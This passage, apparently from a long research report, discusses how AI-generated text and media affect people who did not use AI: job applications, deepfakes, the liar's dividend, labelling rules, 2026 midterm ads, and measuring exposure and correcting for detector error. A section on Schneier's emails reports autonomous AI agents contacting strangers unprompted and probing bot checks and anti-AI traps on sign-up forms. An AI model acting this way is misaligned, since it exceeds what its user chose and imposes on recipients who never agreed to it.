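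AI can also save recipients time. A tenant who gets a clear letter in their first language may not need to ask a friend to translate it. Surveys about "workslop" can't measure this benefit because their questions cover only bad work.

### Job applications

A carefully tailored cover letter used to give employers some evidence that an applicant would do the job well, because writing one took effort. Economists call such evidence a *signal*. It works only if good candidates find it easier or more worthwhile to send than weak ones do.

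*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models became common, employers valued a score one standard deviation higher about as much as a $26 lower price. After March 2024, that figure was about $15.

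Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually tailored it better and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. More than three quarters of proposals took under two minutes, but the effort was still informative. In the later period, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

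Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals reveal nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers gained very slightly because lower wages made up for weaker hires. These results come from a model built on data from before language models, and they assume the signal is lost completely, whereas employers in the real market still gave tailoring some weight.

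In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the effects of the same platform's launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between a letter and the job post. Across 5.8 million applications, the link between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52% after the launch.

The link fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. This difference is the most important result for applicants who wrote their own letters. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so they seem to have become more sceptical of good letters in general. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, so the 36% isn't a reliable estimate for letters written without AI.

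An applicant who used no AI can be affected even though nobody sent them an AI-written message. Employers who have read other people's AI-written letters now give the applicant's own letter less credit. Newcomers may lose the most. Cui and colleagues found that employers put 22% more weight on workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact, and newcomers have had little chance to build a reputation.

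However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Their data cover only about five months after the launch, so larger effects might have come later. Or employers may have coped well by using other information.

Whether AI makes it harder to judge applicants depends on whom it helps most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of an application as

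*s* = *a* + *e* + *g* + *ε*,

where *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *g* is the boost from AI and *ε* is noise. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 4 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 8, and the employer can barely tell them apart. If it adds 4 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they become 12 and 5, and the choice is easier than before.

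Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Evaluators then estimated each writer's expertise, and the researchers compared the estimates with the writers' actual backgrounds. Writers' access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4 to 9% on average and made evaluators more willing to pay for costlier evidence, such as a background check.

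For writers from non-English-speaking countries, access to ChatGPT made evaluators *more* accurate, because it helped experts much more than novices. An engineer who knows the work but struggles with English can use it to show their expertise, which also helps the employer. A policy of rejecting every letter that sounds like AI would eliminate this benefit.

Sometimes an AI system is the first to read a job application that another AI wrote. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference for some models' writing that does not depend on the candidate's quality. The researchers gave every writing model the same instructions, including a length of 350 to 400 words. They had every model sign off as "Alexis" so that evaluators couldn't infer the applicant's gender from the name. If employers rely on such evaluators, a strong candidate could lose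 a place to a weaker one who used a different chatbot.

### Messages that no person chose to send

In all these cases, a person decided to contact the recipient. That may not be true of two emails that the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in full in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026). The sender of each claimed to be an autonomous AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one.

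The first agent, which signed itself Tenner, wrote that it was an instance of Claude with a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It reported that bot tests and other automated defences had repeatedly stopped it, but that it had never faced an identity check. The second agent had surveyed sign-up forms on a network of discussion sites and found that 8 of the 257 sites requiring an application had forms with instructions designed to catch AI applicants.

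If these accounts are true, each agent has a user who started it, but that user may not have chosen Schneier as a recipient or known that an email had gone out. The agent's records might be more useful to an evaluator than an interview with the user. Tenner reported that mail servers had accepted six of its seven outgoing messages, and an evaluator could use a log like that to find the recipients and ask what they thought.

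The accounts may not be true. When a commenter suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. Their style is some evidence that an AI wrote them, but it can't show whether a person decided to send them.

Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent". Some commenters found the research interesting, and one wished agents would send them similar messages. Another said reading the emails made them sad. The label experiments don't help much in predicting these reactions, because they measure how warm or competent a human sender seems, and these emails may have had no human sender.

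The demand on recipients' time could grow quickly. A person who wants to email a thousand security researchers has to find them and write something plausible to each, whereas an agent can do both in the background. One commenter wondered what would happen if a thousand agents all contacted the same few experts. Even at two minutes per email, one message from each agent would take each expert more than 33 hours to handle.

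Clear labels would help recipients sort these messages, but Tenner complained that websites block agents whether or not the agents identify themselves. If people and spam filters also discard anything with an AI label, operators will have a reason to leave the label off. Recipients would then have more reason to suspect every unfamiliar sender, including people who wrote without AI.

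## People who read and watch synthetic media

Viral videos aren't addressed to anyone in particular, so viewers often have less information for judging them than recipients do. They may not know who made a video or why. Suppose one appears to show a town's mayor taking a bribe. Residents will be misinformed if they believe a deepfake, and they will vote without knowing something important if they dismiss a real video as fake. After a year of such videos, some may trust all local news less, including accurate reports. AI can also help readers. A resident who finds official documents hard to follow might understand the town's budget for the first time because a newspaper printed an AI-written summary.

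An evaluator who measures only one of these effects can misjudge the net effect. Suppose 70% of residents believe real videos and 40% believe fakes, and a warning about deepfakes lowers both figures by ten points. The gap between them, which researchers call *discernment*, is still 30 points. If residents see 20 real videos for every fake, the warning causes 20 times as many mistakes as it prevents, but an evaluator who showed people only fakes would conclude that it worked.

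### Why one sitting reveals little about trust

A short randomised trial can test whether people believe a fake or doubt a real recording, because either effect can appear within minutes and concerns a single claim.

General trust changes over months, and a single fake may hardly affect it. Suppose each fake lowers a person's trust in the news by 0.002 points on a seven-point scale. If the effects add up, 500 fakes in a year would lower it by one point, which is a large drop. But if answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experiment that showed people one fake would need almost nine million participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

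The comparison group is also a problem because its members use the same internet as everyone else. If fakes have already lowered trust across the country, both groups start from that lower level, and comparing them won't reveal the decline. Researchers also normally explain to participants at the end that the video was fake, so a follow-up a month later would measure the combined effect of the fake and the explanation.

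In a single-sitting experiment reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Compared with the version that revealed that the video was fake, the deceptive versions did not mislead more people but left viewers more uncertain about what they had seen. People who felt more uncertain also trusted news on social media less. But the researchers randomised which video people saw, not how uncertain they felt, so people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to feel unsure.

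Less trust isn't always harmful. Someone who used to believe every anonymous account may be better off as a sceptic, so researchers should survey trust in reliable and unreliable sources separately.

### How much synthetic text and video persuade

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write its own versions of six articles from covert propaganda campaigns. In their study of 8,221 US adults, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim when they had read nothing about it, 47.4% agreed after reading the original article, and 43.5% agreed after reading GPT-3's version.

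Both effects are large, but the second comparison matters more for evaluating AI. If a propagandist replaces a human-written article with an AI-written one, the reader is no worse off by these figures. The harm would come from cheaper production, if it leads more people to read propaganda or each person to read more of it. The experiment used GPT-3, which is now very old, and measured agreement immediately after reading.

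Results for video are similar. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger found that deepfakes convinced nearly half of their American participants of scandals that never happened. Fake audio and fake text headlines were about as convincing. These deepfakes predate today's video generators, which may produce more convincing fakes, but viewers may also have become more suspicious of video.

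The largest recent persuasion experiments studied chatbot users. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with chatbots, and gave some people a short AI-written message to read instead. The conversations were roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than the message, so applying their results to readers would overstate the effect. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory, partly because readers there rarely know they are in a study, which raises problems of consent. A covert experiment on Reddit provoked an outcry for this reason.

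### A text after 100 rewrites

AI can affect readers through false stories, but perhaps more often they read true material that an AI system has shortened or rephrased, sometimes more than once. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme version of this by passing texts through chains of 100 AI agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next. A final step rewrote the result for a human reader. For each of five types of content, about 200 people then read either the original or the final version.

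| Text | Measure | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story about libraries | Correct answers out of 4 | 3.24 | 1.69 |
| Health text, very cautious | Credibility (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Health text, very assertive | Credibility (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Debate about data privacy | Presents several perspectives fairly (1–7) | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Debate about a campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
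| Personal post, mild emotion | Feels genuine (1–7) | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Personal post, strong emotion | Feels genuine (1–7) | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Readers of the rewritten news story answered 42% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. Most readers of the rewrite knew how much the city would invest (78%) and how many residents supported the plan (88%), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or which councilman had opposed it (1%). The rewrite had cut the story from about 195 words to about 50, so the missing answers were probably no longer in the text. Its readers seem to have absorbed the remaining information about as well as the other group did.

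A human editor who cut the story to 50 words would also have dropped most of the details. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't include a human summary of the same length, so their result shows what readers lose by reading a rewrite instead of the whole story, but not whether using AI adds to that loss. Readers noticed the loss, rating the short version as less informative (2.86 against 3.49). Support for the library project did not differ significantly between the two versions.

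The credibility result is more worrying because readers had no such warning. The health texts were about artificial sweeteners, and some of the originals were far too timid or far too confident, including one that called its claim a "mathematical fact". Rewriting moved them all towards a moderate tone, which readers found more credible and trustworthy. This may well improve the overconfident texts, but it could leave readers of the cautious ones surer than the evidence justifies. Readers did not, however, become more willing to use sweeteners themselves.

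Most of the loss in the news story came in the first 20 rewrites, though few real texts go through all 100. Half of the cautious phrases, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one rewrite, so a story could easily lose its caveats in a single pass through a news app's summariser. In a related test on emotional posts, the largest change came in the last step, a rewrite for a human reader. A language model that judged the texts classed 96% of the anxious posts as anxious after 100 rounds, but only 27% after that last step. Most of the others had become hopeful. Someone who relies on AI summaries of friends' posts might not realise that a friend is struggling.

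An evaluator who tested only long chains would miss that one careful simplification can do much better. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), Markowitz compared the plain-language summaries that scientists write for a journal with simpler ones by GPT-4. People understood the research better after reading GPT-4's summaries and described it in more detail in their own words.

### The liar's dividend

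A politician caught on a damaging recording can falsely claim that AI made it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a denial the *liar's dividend*. The denial works by making people doubt a real recording, so it doesn't require a deepfake, only listeners who know that deepfakes exist.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as fake, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others blamed the politician's opponents, a strategy the researchers call oppositional rallying.

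Both strategies raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and both worked better than apologising or keeping quiet. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. Neither lowered general trust in the media, though a single session is a weak test of that. More support doesn't necessarily mean people disbelieved the story, since a loyal voter may rally to a politician under attack without caring whether the report is accurate.

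The result for video may not last. When researchers ran these experiments, a convincing fake video was much harder to make than it is now, so viewers had better reason to treat video as proof. Repeating the video experiments with today's viewers would be one of the more useful studies on this subject.

A newer case from Sudan suggests that dismissing a recording as a deepfake can also fail when the recording is audio. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares public reactions to Ardol's post with reactions to an actual deepfake, and finds less trust and more uncertainty in Ardol's case. One person replied that Ardol wasn't important enough for anybody to fake. The two posts had different speakers and audiences, and people who reply are not typical readers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the denial.

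*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a problem of inference. A voter sees a recording that has passed a deepfake detector but carries no digital signature proving its origin. Let *π* be the share of all recordings that the voter believes are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches, *f* the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, and *m* the share of genuine recordings with a signature. If nobody can forge a signature, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this recording is genuine as

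*P* = (1 − *π*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *π*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + *π*(1 − *s*)],

and the liar's dividend is 1 − *P*. Take *π* = 10%, *s* = 80% and *f* = 5%. If no recordings have signatures, the dividend is about 2%, so a denial is barely plausible. If 90% of genuine recordings have them, the dividend on the rest rises to 19%. Signatures would protect a broadcaster's footage completely but make it easier to dismiss a bystander who filmed an official on an old phone.

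The model also shows why warnings about deepfakes can help liars. Because *π* is what the voter believes, a wave of alarming news stories can raise the dividend even if the number of fakes stays the same. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people dismissing real material is a bigger worry than people falling for fakes. He may be right, but experiments so far show a clear dividend only for text.

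### What labels do to belief

AI labels are meant to tell readers how an item was made, but readers often treat them as a judgment of its quality too. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

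*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected AI had been used. In another study it reviews, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made. These effects leave readers worse off whenever the labelled item is accurate or good.

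Labels have much less effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and telling people that AI had written them did not significantly change this effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that a label made a text about a policy seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it. It is reasonable for people to be convinced by an argument they know AI wrote if the argument is good.

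Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even though they had seen a warning and believed it. A label can therefore inform viewers without protecting the person in the video.

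Labels can also change how readers judge unlabelled content. When only some false headlines carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more believable, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. According to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even if researchers explain the labelling policy. That evidence comes from warnings about accuracy, so it is only a guess that AI labels work the same way. It is a plausible one, because readers used to seeing AI labels may assume that a person made anything without one.

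Mixing AI and human content also affects how people respond to labelled items. The same review describes a study in which Jakesch and colleagues told participants that AI had written some or all of a set of Airbnb profiles, though people had written every one. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing both kinds. News feeds contain both kinds, so an experiment that gives every item the same label may underestimate the effect of labels.

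The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. A researcher who tested US states' labels on political ads told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates* (2024) that Michigan's label, which uses the word "manipulated", mostly made people think of ordinary video editing, and that they did not assume AI unless the label mentioned it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a political consultants' foundation that put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos. Voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with a disclaimer, so a mistaken label could discredit a genuine recording.

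To evaluate a labelling rule, researchers should measure belief in both true and false items, with and without labels. They should show participants all four kinds together, as in a feed.

### What Article 50 requires

The EU is now introducing marking requirements for synthetic media without a comparison group for measuring their effects. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. EU lawmakers agreed in May to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

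Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. When they publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest, they must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

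These rules leave a lot of synthetic material without a visible label. Readers can't see a machine-readable mark unless an app or platform displays it. A newspaper that has an editor check its AI-written budget summary does not have to mention AI, and neither does a landlord who sends a chatbot's letter to a tenant. The disclosure duties also exempt people acting privately, such as a resident who makes a deepfake of the mayor for fun. In Europe, a missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person made something, and readers who take it as proof may be easier to fool than they were before the rules.

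If Article 50 works well, readers should get better at telling real from synthetic material without losing trust in accurate AI-written text. To check this, regulators would need to compare surveys from before August 2026 with later ones, because counting labels would not show whether readers had changed. Even then, other changes in the same months, such as better video generators, could explain a difference.

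### AI ads in the 2026 US midterms

The United States has no federal rule requiring AI disclaimers on political ads, but more than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media in such ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* from the law firm Wiley. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections that November, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

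The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, published running counts. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) contain the May and September figures, and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) contains the October figures.

| Count published or ending in | AI-made ads found | Spending on them | Share with no AI disclaimer |
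|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

These counts are good evidence that the supply of AI-made ads grew enormously, since the same group found less than $50,000 of spending on them in 2024. The exact numbers are less certain. The Wesleyan Media Project found ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff look for signs of AI, and it says the total is certainly too low. All three methods could easily miss an ad that uses AI for a stock shot of a handshake and has no disclaimer. Searching for disclaimers also makes disclosed ads easier to find, so the true share of ads without a disclaimer may be higher than 70%.

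Earlier counts had similar problems. A few months before the 2024 presidential election, four databases of AI election content each held fewer than 100 examples, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. A Purdue University team that also counted posts by ordinary people had collected almost 500, going back to 2017.

An ad can lack a disclaimer without deceiving anyone. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad with millions of views in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, seems to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". Few viewers can have thought that he recorded the song, but some may have come away with a false idea of his policies. An evaluator who asked only whether the video was real would miss that. An ad by Talarico's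 opponent, Ken Paxton, is closer to an ordinary deception. It showed a synthetic Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented monologue on God and gender.

The election results don't show that AI-generated political ads had no effect. After the election, NPR ran an article headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans had paid for most of the ads and lost heavily, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. But if Talarico won by three points and the ads had cost him one, he would have won by four without them. The ads might instead have helped him by annoying voters who dislike AI. Campaigns also choose where to advertise, and may spend most where they fear losing, which would make even an effective ad look useless.

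Any effect on votes was probably small. *The small effects of political advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports tests of 49 political ads on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad changed people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. National swings and local scandals can easily hide an effect of that size in an election result. To detect it, campaigns or platforms would have to show an AI-made ad to a random set of voters and an ordinary ad with the same message to others, then survey both groups.

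That design would still miss the effect that worries Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, who told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to give up on believing anything. Someone who never saw an AI-made ad could stop believing anything because of news coverage of the ads alone, and the study would count them in the comparison group as unaffected.

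## Measuring who was exposed, and to how much

The spending figures show that campaigns promoted far more AI-made ads in 2026 than in 2024, but not how many voters watched one. An evaluator also needs that number to estimate how the ads affected voters. *Exposure* means that a non-user encounters an AI output, or that other people encounter it and then treat the non-user differently.

Exposure is the result of several steps, each of which needs its own data. In the case of the fake video of a mayor accepting a bribe, someone makes and publishes it, and a platform shows it to a resident. The resident may scroll past it, or may notice it with or without recognising that it is AI-generated.

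| Step | Data that could show it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Made | AI companies' counts of outputs | Many outputs never reach anyone but the user |
| Published | Crawls of websites, newspapers and public posts | Crawlers can't read private messages, most apps or pages behind a login |
| Reaches someone | Browsing records, donated viewing histories, platforms' logs | Print, television and untracked devices leave no record |
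| Noticed | Eye-tracking, viewing time, questions about content | People may read differently in a laboratory, and an open page may have no reader |
| Recognised as AI | Surveys, viewers' comments and corrections | A fake that fools everyone leaves no trace |

### From outputs to audiences

Even very large counts from the first two steps can be poor evidence about audiences. *Measured from the feed* (2026) combines figures for eight services to estimate that about 6.2 billion AI-generated videos are made a year, including 3.8 billion from xAI's Grok Imagine. Many of these may be drafts that only the user watched. For OpenAI's Sora, the researchers could count the videos users had made public, and recorded 3.3 million in 54 days.

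The best evidence for text comes from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages covering 2019 to 2026 from Common Crawl, a public web archive. It estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited.

People who browse the web probably see less AI text than its share of pages suggests. AI text was on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small local businesses, but on only 11.6% of pages on the most connected ones. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most connected sites, although these hold only about 4% of the pages. Real people don't follow links at random, and the crawl leaves out apps, pages behind a login and short posts, where many people do much of their reading.

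Audits of search results come a little closer to measuring what audiences see. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 TikTok results for various hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. In one round of Polish searches about the pope, more than 53% of the results contained synthetic images, but the audit can't show how many people ran that search.

A study of web browsing would miss people who read AI-generated articles on paper, because reading in print leaves no digital record. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector classed 5.2% of recent articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. Many of the AI-generated articles also appeared in print.

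### Whose exposure matters

Readers and recipients see the output that may affect them, but for described people, the exposure that matters is often someone else's. A survey of the landlord's neighbour would record no exposure if only other residents had read about the invented warnings.

An evaluator therefore has to find the audience, and a general panel of the public is a poor way to do that. If 5,000 of roughly 260 million American adults saw a false claim about one private person, a random panel of 900 adults would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. It makes more sense to start from the output. A search company could count how often it displayed an overview containing a particular false statement, and a platform could count the accounts that opened a particular image.

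### What people report

Surveys are the cheapest way to ask about exposure. In a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, 14.1% said they had experienced abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images of themselves. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,403 UK adults whether they had seen deepfakes. Half (50.2%) said they had come across deepfakes of celebrities, 34.1% deepfakes of politicians and 18.8% pornographic deepfakes.

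Sippy and colleagues also tested whether people's memories were reliable. They asked about six political deepfakes that had circulated in the UK, such as audio of Keir Starmer swearing at staff, and five they had made up. On average, 9.1% of respondents recalled each real item and 3.5% recalled each invented one. The researchers took the difference and put true recall at 5.7%, so more than a third of the apparent exposure may have been false memory or guesswork. This assumes that people are equally likely to misremember real and invented items. The 5.7% is also an average per deepfake, so the share of people who had come across at least one of the six was probably higher.

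The larger problem is that people can't report a deepfake they took for a real recording. A resident who believed the video of the mayor would honestly answer "no" when asked whether they had seen a deepfake of a politician. In the UK survey, 66.1% of respondents were unsure whether they could spot a deepfake, and only 17.4% were confident they could.

People can report only the deepfakes they recognise, so reported exposure can fall while actual exposure rises. If residents see 50 deepfakes in a year and recognise 60% of them, they can report 30. If they see 100 better fakes the next year and recognise 20%, they can report only 20. Differences between groups are also ambiguous. Men and younger people reported seeing more deepfakes in most of Sippy and colleagues' categories, perhaps because they saw more or because they recognised more.

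Surveys can partly avoid this by asking about content. A researcher could ask whether people had seen a video of the mayor taking an envelope of cash, without mentioning AI, and also ask about a few videos that never existed to measure false recall. Respondents then have to remember the video but don't need to know it was fake. This works only for content the researchers already know about.

Labels and corrections on social media also miss AI content. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* estimates that TikTok actively labels less than 1.38% of the AI content on its platform. On X, users can write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) used these notes to identify AI-made posts, so it could count a fake only if somebody had recognised it and written a helpful note. Searching the notes for phrases such as "AI-generated"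 would miss still more, because about 40% of notes on synthetic images contain no such explicit phrase, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026).

### What devices record

Browsing records can capture exposure to AI that people don't remember or recognize. For Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), researchers bought a month of browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. In the same study, 93% visited a page that mentioned AI, but this figure includes pages written by people, so it doesn't measure exposure to AI-generated text.

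Self-reports give a similar figure. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, 65% said they came across the summaries at least sometimes, 17% said rarely or never, and 13% weren't sure. The 65% is close to the browsing study's 58%, but this is weak evidence that self-reports are accurate, because the two studies involved different people five months apart and the browsing study counted summaries only on Google. A proper test would put the survey question to people whose browsing the researchers had already recorded, which would also show what the unsure respondents had seen.

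Tracking also has gaps. Pew Research Center began its browsing study with 1,254 panel members but lost more than a quarter of them because they had left the panel, declined to share their records or been inactive that month. People willing to install a tracking app may also browse differently from everyone else. The data covered web browsers but not other apps. The researchers also could not retrieve personalised feeds, images or video, so they could not have told whether any panel member had watched the mayor's video.

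Data donation can fill part of that gap. In many apps, people can download a record of their own activity and pass it to researchers. For *SILC* (2026), 100 TikTok users did this for $15 each. Their histories listed every video they had seen, when they saw it, and how long they watched, and the median history contained 46,600 different videos. The study was about video delivery, but the same records could show how much synthetic video each person saw. Viewing time would help separate videos people watched from ones they flicked past. The donors were volunteers who used TikTok regularly, so the results would not describe the whole population.

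Even a complete log doesn't show that someone noticed an item. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that adding AI answers to a news site's search showed each reader an average of 126 extra words, but it describes these as words shown "rather than words verified as read". Eye-tracking can check this. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read AI-assisted news with a detailed disclosure, a one-line disclosure or none. Such a study can show whether readers look at a disclosure at all, though people who know their eyes are being tracked may read more carefully than usual.

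### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Once researchers have a list of what people saw, they need to know which items came from AI. With tens of thousands of items per person, they have to use a detector, and two error rates matter. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI items that the detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of human-made items that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags overall is

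flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 12% of items as AI-made, the true share is about 10.3%, close to the raw figure. If it flags 4%, the true share is only about 1.1%. In that case, out of 1,000 items, it would have caught about 10 of the 11 or 12 that AI made and wrongly flagged about 30 others, so about three quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

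If the detector's specificity were 0.99 rather than 0.97, a flagged share of 4% would imply a true share of 3.4%, about three times as high. At a specificity of 0.97, a TikTok history of 46,600 videos would produce about 1,400 flags even if every video were genuine.

Laboratory error rates may not hold in the field, because a test collection rarely resembles what people see. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human-written text in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online and nearly every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates.

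Relying on the laboratory figure would have greatly overestimated how many of the bilingual pages AI had written. The detector flagged 28.5% of them. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.725, roughly what the detector achieved on AI-written English in collections it had not trained on, the laboratory figure leads to an estimate that AI wrote about 38% of the pages. Using the specificity from the old pages instead reduces that estimate to zero.

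Researchers can't use old pages to measure a detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text it catches, because those pages contain almost no AI text. They have to rely on collections of text they know AI wrote, and the result depends on the collection. In English, the same detector caught between 66% and 100% of the AI text. In other languages it caught 36%, and the test texts came from 2023 models. Visokay and colleagues carry much of this uncertainty into their estimates, but newer models may write in ways that no existing collection represents.

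Even careful studies can disagree widely about how much of the web is written with AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used Common Crawl, as Visokay and colleagues did, and a version of the same detector. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, without correcting for errors. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate for English-only pages a month later is 32.8%.

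The correction alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged about 1% of the pre-ChatGPT pages in their study, so its specificity was about 0.99. With a sensitivity of 0.725, the correction raises their 10% to 12.6%. To reach 32.8%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages. It may have missed more than the benchmark implies, because its lower false-positive rate suggests a stricter threshold, which would also miss more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded very short pages, and they found less AI text on short pages than on long ones. Running both methods on the same pages would show how much each difference matters.

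Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Pew Research Center compared the detector with a commercial model from the same company and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. But when most pages are human-written, two detectors will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages. The two models may also make the same mistakes, because one company built both.

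### Counting hidden victims with two lists

Detectors and viewing records can measure an audience, but they can't count the people depicted in sexualised fakes. The Grok estimate of 3 million is a count of images, not the people in them, and UNICEF's survey could count only children who knew about the images and were willing to say so. Two methods from other fields are meant to estimate how many people such counts miss.

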